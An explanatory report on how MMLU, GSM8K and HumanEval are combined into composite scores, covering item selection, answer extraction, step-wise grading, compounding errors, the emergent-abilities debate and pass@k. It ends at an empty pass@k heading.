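# Combining MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval into One Score

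## The three tests and the sets that combine them

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue any text it is given. Researchers compare these models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with a rule for marking the answers. MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval are often used together. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks. Many papers combine the three into one evaluation set and report each model's average score.

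An item is one question or problem in a test. A metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a number. A composite score is one number computed from the scores on several tests.

### The three tests

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, at a time when new tests of language understanding soon became too easy for models. Models had passed human level on one popular benchmark within a year of its release, and had nearly reached it on the harder successor about a year later. MMLU was meant to be broader. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and is intended to measure what a model has learned during pretraining, the stage in which it learns from bulk text. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing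 exam and the Graduate Record Examination, a graduate school entrance test. Every question has four options. In one high-school mathematics question, the model has to count the numbers in the list from 25 to 100. The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the correct answer is 76.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions as a compromise, because anyone can mark them. They knew of proposals to test models on free writing, but it is hard to grade and had no standard metric. They report collecting 15,908 questions, though the parts they list add up to 15,904: five per subject as worked examples, 1,540 for tuning settings (the validation split) and 14,079 for the test itself. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5% right. The paper estimates expert accuracy at about 89.8%, partly by guesswork. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored 43.9%, compared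 with 25% for blind guessing.

OpenAI released GSM8K a year later. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to study why models that wrote fluent prose still failed at reasoning in several steps, where one early mistake spoils everything after it. The set was also meant for testing verifiers, models trained to judge whether another model's solution is correct. It holds about 8,500 word problems, of which 1,319 form the test split. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. The four batches make 96 cookies, so each person gets six.

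Freelancers on the hiring site Upwork wrote the first thousand problems, and the data-labelling company Surge AI then helped scale up the work. Workers checked one another's problems by solving them, and Cobbe and colleagues fixed or discarded those on which the answers differed. In a second check on a smaller sample, answers still differed on 1.7% of the problems. One of the three examples at the front of the paper has a wrong reference answer. Six people at a party drink from a stock of 36 sodas: three have three each, two have four each and one has five. That leaves 14, but the reference solution adds an extra 3 to the number drunk and gets 11.

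HumanEval also comes from OpenAI. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, built it to test Codex, a GPT model with extra training on public code. It has 164 problems in the programming language Python, some of them comparable to simple questions from a software job interview. For each problem the model sees the first line of a function and its docstring, the plain-language description that programmers place at the top, and has to write the rest. An easy one is called `incr_list`. According to its docstring, the function returns a list with every element increased by 1, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. One line is enough:

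`return [i + 1 for i in l]`

Unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, then run the function on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The 12-billion-parameter version of Codex passed the tests for `incr_list` in about 90% of attempts. It passed in about 0.5% of attempts on the hardest example in the paper, which involves unscrambling a string after another function has rotated its letters in groups of three. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of all the problems and GPT-3 solved none.

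Chen and colleagues wrote every problem by hand because Codex had trained on a large share of the code on GitHub, which is full of solutions to existing exercises. For example, more than ten public repositories held answers to problems from a single programming-contest site.

### How a combined set is built

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, break any evaluation into three steps: selecting items, scoring them and aggregating the scores. For a model $m$ and a benchmark $Q$ with items $q$, they write

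$$\text{EVALUATE}(m, Q) = \underset{q \,\in\, \text{SELECT}(Q)}{\text{AGGREGATE}} \; \text{SCORE}(m, q)$$

SELECT picks the items to use, SCORE marks the model's answer to each one, and AGGREGATE turns the marks into a result for the benchmark. Plain accuracy is the special case in which SELECT keeps every item, SCORE gives 1 or 0, and AGGREGATE takes the mean. A composite score needs a second aggregation across benchmarks, and its inputs come from three different SCORE functions.

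Researchers select different questions from the three tests, even though each test comes with a fixed test split. Three papers on multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model work on a question together, show how much these selections can differ: *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *AgentFactory* (2026) and *Codebook Agent* (2026).

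| Paper | MMLU items | GSM8K items | HumanEval items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 153, from the validation split | 1,319 | 164 listed |
| *AgentFactory* | 1,000, drawn at random | full test split | full set |
| *Codebook Agent* | 1,530 | 1,314 | 160 |

The number of questions used varies most for MMLU, presumably because it is much the longest of the three tests and running all of it costs money. Wang and colleagues used 153 questions, fewer than three per subject, while a model-merging study, *Black-Box Optimization of Mixed Binary-Continuous Variables* (2026), used 14,042. Both papers call the result MMLU. A paper may also score fewer problems than it lists. Wang and colleagues list 164 HumanEval problems, but they set aside 40 from each benchmark for training and kept those out of the evaluation, so they cannot have scored all 164. The HumanEval percentages in one of their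 comparisons (92.56, 90.91, 88.43 and 87.60) fit a set of 121.

The prompt is the text that the model receives along with the item. Hendrycks and colleagues opened theirs with a line naming the subject, added up to five examples with their answers, and then put the question. Researchers call a prompt with examples few-shot and one without them zero-shot. The largest GPT-3 scored about 37.7% on MMLU without examples and 43.9% with them. Writing out the working made a larger difference on GSM8K, where a 6-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when Cobbe and colleagues trained it to give only the final answer. For HumanEval, Chen and colleagues used no examples beyond those in the docstring.

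Sampling settings are the third choice. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws from those probabilities according to a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely ones more often. Cobbe and colleagues generated one solution per problem at temperature 0. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature depends on how many attempts the model gets. For one mid-sized model it was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied and only one of them has to work. The settings in the multi-agent papers also differ. Wang and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, while the main experiments in *Codebook Agent* used 0.7 and capped each output at 1,024 tokens.

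The software then has to extract an answer from the model's output. In the original MMLU procedure, it compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the letter with the highest, so the model doesn't write anything. For GSM8K, the software has to find the final number at the end of a worked solution. For HumanEval, it has to decide where the function ends, because the model will otherwise continue and write another one. Chen and colleagues cut the text off at markers such as the start of a new function or class.

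HumanEval also needs a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that keeps a program away from the host machine, because marking the test means running code that nobody has read. Such code is often wrong, and it could also do harm, since the training data from GitHub includes malicious programs. Chen and colleagues built their sandbox on gVisor and added firewall rules that blocked all network traffic except what the experiment required.

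Wang and colleagues combined MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval with three further maths tests and took the unweighted average of the six percentages. Their system scored 92.81 on MMLU, 95.00 on GSM8K and 92.56 on HumanEval, and its average across all six tests was 93.81.

### The SMoRA set

This report uses the combined set from *Each Rank Could be an Expert* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) as its running example and calls it "the SMoRA set", after the paper's fine-tuning method. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on more specific material.

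It builds on LoRA, a popular training technique that takes little compute. LoRA keeps the model's original weights $W_0$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds to them, so that an input $x$ gives $W_0x + BAx$. The inner dimension that $A$ and $B$ share is called the rank, and a higher rank means more parameters to train. A known weakness of LoRA is that when the training material mixes several subjects, the same few parameters have to serve all of them, and progress on one can undo progress on another. One remedy is to train several small LoRA modules, known as experts, and add a router that selects which to use for each input. Zhao and colleagues make the experts as small as possible by treating each of 64 ranks as a separate expert, and the router switches on eight at a time.

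To find out whether this helps, they needed training material from unlike fields and a test for each field. The training mixture covers five:

- general instructions: Databricks-dolly-15k
- medicine: GenMedGPT and clinic-10k
- law: Lawyer-Instruct and US-Terms
- mathematics: the training split of GSM8K
- code: CodeAlpaca

The starting model is Llama-2-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. The evaluation uses MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval but has six columns of scores, because two groups of MMLU subjects, Law and Medical, have their own columns and HumanEval has two. The MMLU columns, including Law and Medical, report accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. GSM8K uses what the paper calls step-wise exact match, which requires both the reasoning and the final answer to be right. The HumanEval columns report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes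 all the unit tests, with k set to 1 and to 10.

The paper compares eight methods. LoRA-64 is ordinary LoRA with rank 64. The three MoE rows (for "mixture of experts") each have eight experts of rank 8, and the router uses the best one, the best two or a weighted blend of all eight. SMEAR blends the experts' parameters instead of their outputs. HydraLoRA pairs a single shared matrix $A$ with four different matrices $B$, and MoSLoRA inserts an extra trainable matrix between $A$ and $B$. These are the published results, in per cent, with the highest average at the top:

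| Method | MMLU | Law | Medical | GSM8K | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMoRA | 41.70 | 45.20 | 43.81 | 34.95 | 18.90 | 35.37 | 36.66 |
| LoRA-64 | 41.45 | 41.79 | 44.61 | 34.80 | 18.90 | 29.88 | 35.24 |
| MoSLoRA | 40.65 | 43.32 | 41.38 | 33.66 | 18.29 | 30.49 | 34.63 |
| MoE-Soft | 41.52 | 43.98 | 41.57 | 28.89 | 15.85 | 30.97 | 33.79 |
| SMEAR | 40.68 | 45.35 | 38.31 | 27.90 | 16.46 | 26.83 | 32.59 |
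| HydraLoRA | 41.54 | 42.38 | 39.50 | 27.14 | 15.85 | 28.05 | 32.41 |
| MoE-Top2 | 39.92 | 39.65 | 39.71 | 31.39 | 15.24 | 25.00 | 31.82 |
| MoE-Top1 | 38.53 | 38.41 | 34.35 | 26.46 | 15.85 | 30.49 | 30.68 |

SMoRA leads on some tasks but not all, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as superior on all of them. It comes first on GSM8K, on MMLU and on HumanEval with ten attempts. It ties with LoRA-64 on HumanEval with one attempt and comes second on Law (behind SMEAR) and on Medical (behind LoRA-64).

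Zhao and colleagues follow the design of *HydraLoRA* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced one of the eight methods and used the same training data and six columns. Its appendix defines the two MMLU groups. Law consists of professional law and international law, and Medical consists of clinical knowledge, professional medicine and college medicine. Tian and colleagues gave the model eight worked examples on GSM8K and none on the other tests.

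In the older paper, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each field, so the medical score comes from a model trained on medical data and the HumanEval scores from one trained on code. Each row in their main table therefore shows the results of one method across five models, and they did not report an average. Zhao and colleagues mixed the training data, so each row describes a single model, and they added the average as a final column.

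HydraLoRA's scores differ between the two set-ups. Tian and colleagues report 47.22% on MMLU and 22.27% on GSM8K, starting from the same Llama-2-7b, which scores 38.88% and 10.38% without fine-tuning. In the SMoRA paper, HydraLoRA gets 41.54% and 27.14%, almost six points worse on MMLU and almost five points better on GSM8K. The mixed training data is the most likely cause, but probably not the only one, since the two versions of HydraLoRA also differ in size (four $B$ matrices in the later paper, three on average in the earlier one).

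### Who else uses the three tests

Zhao and colleagues wanted to know whether one model could hold several skills at once. Researchers who work on model merging have much the same question. They combine the weights of several fine-tuned models into one without further training, and worry that the result will lose its parents' strengths. In *Fine, I'll Merge It Myself*, Su and Geiping (2025) merged three versions of Llama-2-13b, one tuned for maths, one for code and one for following instructions. The maths model scored 64.22% on GSM8K but 7.32% on HumanEval, while the instruction model scored 3.79% and 38.41%. Averaged over five tests (MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, a harder maths test and a second coding test), their best merge scored 37.96%, against 31.10% for the best parent. They searched for good merges on one set of data and reported scores on another. For MMLU, they used the validation split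 for the search and the test split for the final result.

Later merging papers use the same tests on newer models, though they don't always average the scores. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) merges parent models of different sizes and includes all three tests among many others. One merge of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 14-billion-parameter one scored 90.45% on GSM8K and 76.30% on MMLU, slightly above the better parent on both. In *Black-Box Optimization of Mixed Binary-Continuous Variables*, the separate scores show that merging mainly hurt performance on GSM8K. Simple averaging of two Mistral models scored 50.40% on MMLU, close to the better parent's 51.10%, but no merging method matched that parent's 36.77% on GSM8K.

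Researchers who design multi-agent systems are the other main users of the trio. They give copies of a model different roles, let them exchange messages, and try to work out which arrangement answers best for the money. An arrangement that helps with a maths problem may add nothing on a factual question, so it is useful to test on different kinds of task. Wang and colleagues adjust the number of roles to how well the underlying model is likely to do on each question. They report an average of 93.81% over their six tests, compared with 80.76% for the same model, GPT-4o, working alone. *AgentFactory* includes the trio among eight benchmarks in five fields, including medicine and finance. *Codebook Agent* uses GSM8K and HumanEval in its main comparison, and MMLU to check whether the method carries over to another kind of task.

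## What counts as a right answer on MMLU and GSM8K

Accuracy is the simplest metric in the SMoRA set. Take a test with $N$ items, and write $a_i$ for the reference answer to item $i$ and $\hat{a}_i$ for the model's answer. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{a}_i = a_i]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. Before anyone can compute this, they have to decide how to get $\hat{a}_i$ out of the model, what counts as agreement, and which items belong in $N$.

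Exact match is one rule for agreement. It counts an answer as right only if it equals the reference answer. On MMLU the reference answer is a letter, so accuracy and exact match come to the same thing, and Zhao and colleagues in fact define their MMLU accuracy as an exact match. On GSM8K the model writes out a solution, and exact match normally looks only at the number at the end. Step-wise exact match adds a condition. If $s_i$ is 1 when every step of the reasoning is right and 0 otherwise, an item scores

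$$s_i \times \mathbb{1}[\hat{a}_i = a_i]$$

The GSM8K problem about Beth's cookies (four batches of two dozen, shared by 16 people) separates these rules. The reference solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, multiplies 8 by 12 to get 96, and divides by 16 to get 6. Here are five invented responses:

| Response | Exact match on the final answer | Step-wise exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96, 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | right | right |
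| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 86, 86 ÷ 16 = 5.375 | wrong | wrong |
| 4 + 2 = 6, so each person gets 6 | right | wrong |
| 24 ÷ 16 = 1.5 per batch, 4 × 1.5 = 6 | right | depends on how one checks the steps |
| The reference steps, ending in "6.0" | depends on how one compares numbers | depends on how one compares numbers |

### Reading an answer off a model

MMLU looks as if it should be free of such trouble, since every answer is one of four letters. But there are at least three ways to find out which letter a model "chose". The original MMLU code compares only the probabilities of the four letters. HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford, lets the model produce text and checks whether it produced the right letter. The Evaluation Harness, a tool from the non-profit EleutherAI, did something else in its version of January 2023. It computed the probability of each complete answer, letter and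 text together, by adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

$$\log P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{j} \log P(t_j \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

The option with the highest total is taken as the model's answer. An evaluator can also divide each total by the number of tokens in the option to reduce the effect of length.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example in which the scoring rules produce different results. A model assigns the right letter the highest probability among the four options, but assigns the word "Zygote" an even higher one. The original code marks this right, while HELM marks it wrong because the model would have written "Zygote". Putting worked examples in the prompt makes such cases rarer, which is one reason evaluators usually include five examples.

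Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looked into the matter because the MMLU scores of Meta's LLaMA models on its public leaderboard were far below those in Meta's own paper. It ran all three implementations on the same eight models. The scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
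| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B lost almost 15 points under the Harness, while Falcon-40B lost three and moved from third place to first. The weak models gained points, and Falcon-7B overtook LLaMA-7B. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 38 points to 19, so the choice of implementation also changes how much MMLU can contribute to differences between models' average scores.

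The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reading method, because the prompts differed too. The Harness left out the line naming the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options. HELM's prompt also differed slightly from the original, but its scores stayed within 2.4 points of the original's. EleutherAI's contributors later updated the Harness to match the original implementation.

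The problem persists with newer models. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions by running ten models on them. On one multiple-choice benchmark, RedSage-Bench, Google's Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when they compared the probabilities of the options and 45.7% when they extracted an answer from generated text. The same change raised Qwen3.6's score from 59.2% to 85.9%, reversing the order of the two models.

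One of the eight benchmarks, MMLU-CS, consists of 100 MMLU questions on computer security. Berriche and colleagues ranked the models on it using both the published scoring procedure and a standardised one. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was −0.47. Gemma-4 rose six places, and the four models specialised in cybersecurity fell by three to seven. The only scoring problem they list for this benchmark is the difference between comparing probabilities and reading generated text.

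### Answers that nobody can read

Once a model writes text, some of its outputs will contain no usable answer. An evaluator can count these as wrong or leave them out:

$$\frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{all items}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{items with a readable answer}}$$

Papers use "accuracy" for both the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of readable answers that are correct. If a model gives 80 readable answers to 100 questions and 60 of them are right, its accuracy is 60% by the first definition and 75% by the second.

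The cybersecurity audit contains a much more extreme case. In a task on identifying the root cause of a software vulnerability, Gemma-4 produced two readable answers out of 1,000, and both were right. The benchmark's code left out unreadable answers and reported 100.0%. Counted over all 1,000 items, the score is 0.2%. On a different benchmark, SecEval, the same model had an accuracy of 9.5%, so anyone who put the two numbers side by side would have concluded that Gemma-4 was perfect at one task and hopeless at the other. Under the standardised procedure it scored 70.9% on the root-cause task and 78.3% on SecEval. The apparent gap of 90 points disappeared and the order reversed. (Part of SecEval's low score had another cause. The wording of the prompt led Gemma-4 to pick one option on questions with several right ones.)

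Another task in the audit, which asks models to rate the severity of vulnerabilities, had the same fault. The benchmark left out unreadable answers, which nine of the ten models had given. When Berriche and colleagues scored these answers as maximally wrong, the nine models' scores fell by a median of 55.9 points.

These are the worst cases, and they come from one field. For most models the choice of procedure matters much less. Among the eight models affected by the switch between probabilities and generated text, the median change was 2.8 points. But readers can't notice the exceptions in an average of several tests, because a score of 100.0% is added in like any other percentage.

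*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026), a study of how models handle unusual ways of splitting text into tokens, scores MMLU by the first token the model generates and counts anything other than A, B, C or D as wrong. This keeps every item in the denominator, but a response that begins with "The answer is" is marked wrong even if the correct letter follows.

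### The final number on GSM8K

GSM8K has no answer options, so graders usually find the final number in the response and match it against the reference. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) points out that every final answer in the set is an integer, so the answers can be compared as strings of characters.

This works as long as the model writes its integers in the same way as the reference. A string comparison treats "42.0", "$42" and "forty-two" as different from "42". Converting both answers to numbers first makes "42.0" match "42". Jain and colleagues use two rules in the same paper. For ordinary GSM8K, they extract the last number in the text and require an exact match. For a variant in which the model writes a Python function that returns the answer, they accept any value within one millionth of the reference, so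 42.0 counts as 42. *CHORD* (2026), which uses GSM8K to study false statements by models, normalises numbers where appropriate before comparing answers.

Taking the last number in a response as the answer can mark a correct response wrong. If a model writes "Each person gets 6 cookies (96 ÷ 16)", the extracted answer is 16 instead of 6.

Answer formatting can greatly change a model's score. Berriche and colleagues scored one set of outputs from Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, by two rules that RedSage-Bench offers. The model got 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match, which is more lenient about what follows the answer. Formatting probably matters far less within the SMoRA table than in a comparison of models from different developers, because all eight methods in the table trained the same model on GSM8K's own solutions and the outputs are likely to end in much the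 same way.

Final-answer matching can also mark a response correct when its reasoning is wrong, as with the response that adds 4 and 2 and happens to get 6. When Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K, they trained verifiers on solutions labelled only by their final answers, and noted that some solutions labelled correct would contain flawed reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind measured how often models reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. For each model, they took 200 problems it had answered correctly and asked people to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. In the best earlier result, from Google's PaLM-540B, 14.0% of the correct answers had at least one wrong step. For their own best model, the figure was 3.4%.

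Two models with nearly the same score can differ considerably on this measure. DeepMind trained one 70-billion-parameter model by rewarding correct final answers and another on the written solutions in GSM8K. With majority voting over 96 attempts, the first got 76.5% of final answers right and the second 77.7%. But 19.8% of the first model's right answers contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. Multiplying the share of right answers by the share of those with sound reasoning gives step-wise scores of about 61% and 69%, which widens the gap between the models from about one point to more than seven.

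The human raters often disagreed, however. The 19.8% is an average over raters. It would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. The second model's range is 4.8% to 18.0%, so the two models' ranges overlap.

Later evidence suggests that faulty reasoning behind right answers is fairly rare on GSM8K but common on harder tests. *ProcessBench* (2024) collects model-written solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. Of its 200 GSM8K solutions with a correct final answer, seven (3.5%) contain a reasoning error. The share is 32.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, another competition-level set.

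### Checking the steps

Step-wise exact match is meant to catch these cases. The SMoRA paper defines it in a single line of its appendix and does not explain who or what decided whether the reasoning was correct.

Comparing each step literally with the reference solution, as the name suggests they did, would reject a lot of good work. The reference solution to the cookie problem has 8 dozen and 96 cookies as intermediate results. A model that first works out each person's share of one batch gets 24 ÷ 16 = 1.5 and then 4 × 1.5 = 6. Both steps are valid, but only the final 6 matches a result in the reference. Comparing the wording would be even stricter, since Cobbe and colleagues let the problem writers explain their solutions in their own styles.

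A less strict version compares only the intermediate results, not the wording, but it would still reject the 1.5. Uesato and colleagues tested this idea in a related setting, labeling individual steps to train a model that grades reasoning. They found that human labels worked better than labels made by matching the intermediate results as strings, and said they had no reliable way to check the steps with a program.

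That leaves grading by humans or by a second language model. The eight GSM8K scores in the SMoRA table all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 1,319, so Zhao and colleagues apparently scored the full test split for each method, for a total of 10,552 solutions. They mention neither human graders nor a judge model. They quite possibly just matched the final answers, as most papers do, but the paper doesn't include enough detail to confirm this.

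Grading only the final answer could affect the ranking on GSM8K. SMoRA answered 461 problems correctly (34.95%) and LoRA-64 answered 459 (34.80%). If 3.5% of correct answers rest on a wrong step, as in *ProcessBench*, checking the steps would remove about 16 solutions from each total. LoRA-64 would move ahead if it lost at least three fewer than SMoRA.

Researchers have since done a lot of work on grading steps, mostly to train models on the quality of their reasoning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses a language model to grade the steps in GSM8K solutions, because they are written in ordinary language and a program can't always verify them. The model receives the problem, the correct final answer and the earlier steps, and grades one step at a time.

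The instructions given to such judges differ in ways that would change a step-wise score:

- *Beyond Correctness* (2025) counts guessing and skipped steps as flaws, alongside errors of logic and arithmetic.
- *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tells the judge to mark a step as incorrect if a later step had to repair it, even when the final answer is right.
- *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) also marks every step that builds on an earlier error.

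Suppose a model writes that 4 × 2 is 6 dozen, corrects this to 8 dozen, and finishes the solution correctly. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* marks the slip as a wrong step, so the solution fails if every step must be right. It also seems to fail under DeepMind's definition because the step states something incorrect. A grader who asks only whether the completed argument holds up would pass it. A terse solution that jumps from "4 batches of 24" to "6 each" would fail under *Beyond Correctness* and probably pass under the other standards.

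For an idea of how well automatic graders do, take *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). It tests several graders on *ProcessBench*, where the task is to find the first wrong step or to say that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error ($A_e$) and one on fully correct solutions ($A_c$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 A_e A_c}{A_e + A_c}$$

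A grader that approves everything gets $A_c = 1$ and $A_e = 0$, so it scores 0. The new method estimates the probability that each partial solution is valid and reports an error at the first step where that probability drops below 0.5. It beat a grader trained on step labels in the same set-up by 9.2%. On MATH, a set of harder school-competition problems, it also beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an established grader, by 4.2%. But the Qwen grader had the best result overall, helped by a large amount of additional step-by-step labelling. A grader trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly. Good step-checking therefore still seems to depend on expensive labels, and a paper that reports a step-wise score should name the grader used.

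### How errors compound

Requiring every step to be right has a simple mathematical consequence. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets a solution of $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. For the two to eight steps of a GSM8K problem, this gives:

| Reliability per step | Two steps | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |
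| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |

The same applies slightly less strongly to ordinary final-answer matching, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Step-wise exact match only excludes the cases where a wrong step still leads to the right answer.

The table matters for anyone who averages GSM8K with MMLU. If a model's reliability on each step of a four-step problem rises from 80% to 90%, and its multiple-choice accuracy also rises by ten points, its maths score goes up by about 25 points and its MMLU score by 10. SMoRA's GSM8K score of 34.95% would correspond to a reliability of about 77% per step if every problem took four steps. The same average includes an MMLU score of 41.70%, which does not compound reliability over several steps in this way.

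Steps in real solutions are not independent. An early mistake tends to make later steps wrong, and some problems are harder than others at every step. If a model gets every step right on half the problems and 80% of steps right on the other half, its average reliability is 90%, but it solves 58% of eight-step problems instead of the 43% expected if steps were independent. The formula is therefore more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

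### Steady progress and sudden gains

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about "emergent abilities", which small models lack and large models have, and which seem to appear abruptly as models grow. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the abruptness usually comes from the metric.

They start from the observation that a model's average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows. For illustration they write this error as a power law, $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $c$ is positive and $\alpha$ is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then

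$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$$

and the probability of getting all $L$ tokens of an answer right is about $p(N)^L$. With a five-token answer, a model that gets each token right half the time scores about 3%. At 70% per token it scores 17%, and at 90% it scores 59%. Plotted against size, this looks like a long flat stretch followed by a leap. If one counts the wrong tokens instead, the expected number is $L(1-p)$, which falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that tokens are not really independent, but say that the approximation reproduces the published curves well enough.

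Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, with multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the larger models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that must change to make the answer right, the improvement became gradual. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually get zero on a test of a hundred. When the researchers generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance.

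"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined the sudden jumps in ability that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large set of language tasks. More than 92% appeared under either exact string match or a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. GSM8K essentially uses the first rule and MMLU the second. The 92% would be weaker evidence that the metrics produce the jumps if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. In a more direct test, the researchers rescored Google's LaMDA models on some of these tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps disappeared.

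Some contrary evidence existed before the paper came out. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which popularised the term, had rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit. The jumps remained on all three, so it concluded that exact match could not fully explain them.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied with experiments on MMLU and GSM8K. They trained more than 30 models from scratch and compared them by pre-training loss, the average next-token error, instead of by size. On both tests the models stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and improved from there. For MMLU they repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, and still found the turning point. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but they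 argue that a better Brier score does not always mean that a model has become better at the task.

Another objection is that a smooth metric can make progress look gradual by giving partial credit to useless answers. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000 but may have only one token wrong, so token edit distance treats the answer as nearly right. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) avoids accuracy because of the warning about thresholds. It reports that several continuous measures change abruptly at once as small models train, including the length of the words the models produce.

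Some of the disagreement may come from looking at single models. Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Zhao and colleagues (not the SMoRA paper) that trained many copies of the same model from different random starting points. Near the size at which an ability appeared, the copies split into those that had learned the task and those that had not. The share that had learned it grew smoothly with size, so each copy could show a real jump while the population changed gradually. Berti and colleagues also cite Sun and Wang (2025), who analyzed 1,186 published models and found no sharp jump with size on MMLU or GSM8K.

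None of the replies disputes that exact match magnifies gains on long answers, but they show that it does not explain every jump. The strongest evidence is Du and colleagues' MMLU result, because an MMLU answer is a single letter, with no steps across which errors could compound. Du and colleagues did not rescore GSM8K with a continuous metric, and compounding step errors are still the simplest explanation for a steep rise on that benchmark.

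## Pass@k and repeated attempts

Exact match is a poor way to grade code, because two correct programs can be written very differently. Researchers used to grade programs by how closely their text matched a reference solution. Chen and colleagues tried this on Codex's HumanEval answers and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. HumanEval therefore grades programs with unit tests.

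A model will usually write a different program each time, so its score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, independently of the others. It then fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The score for the whole test is the mean of this quantity over all the problems. With $k=1$ it is ordinary accuracy.

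### Estimating pass@k

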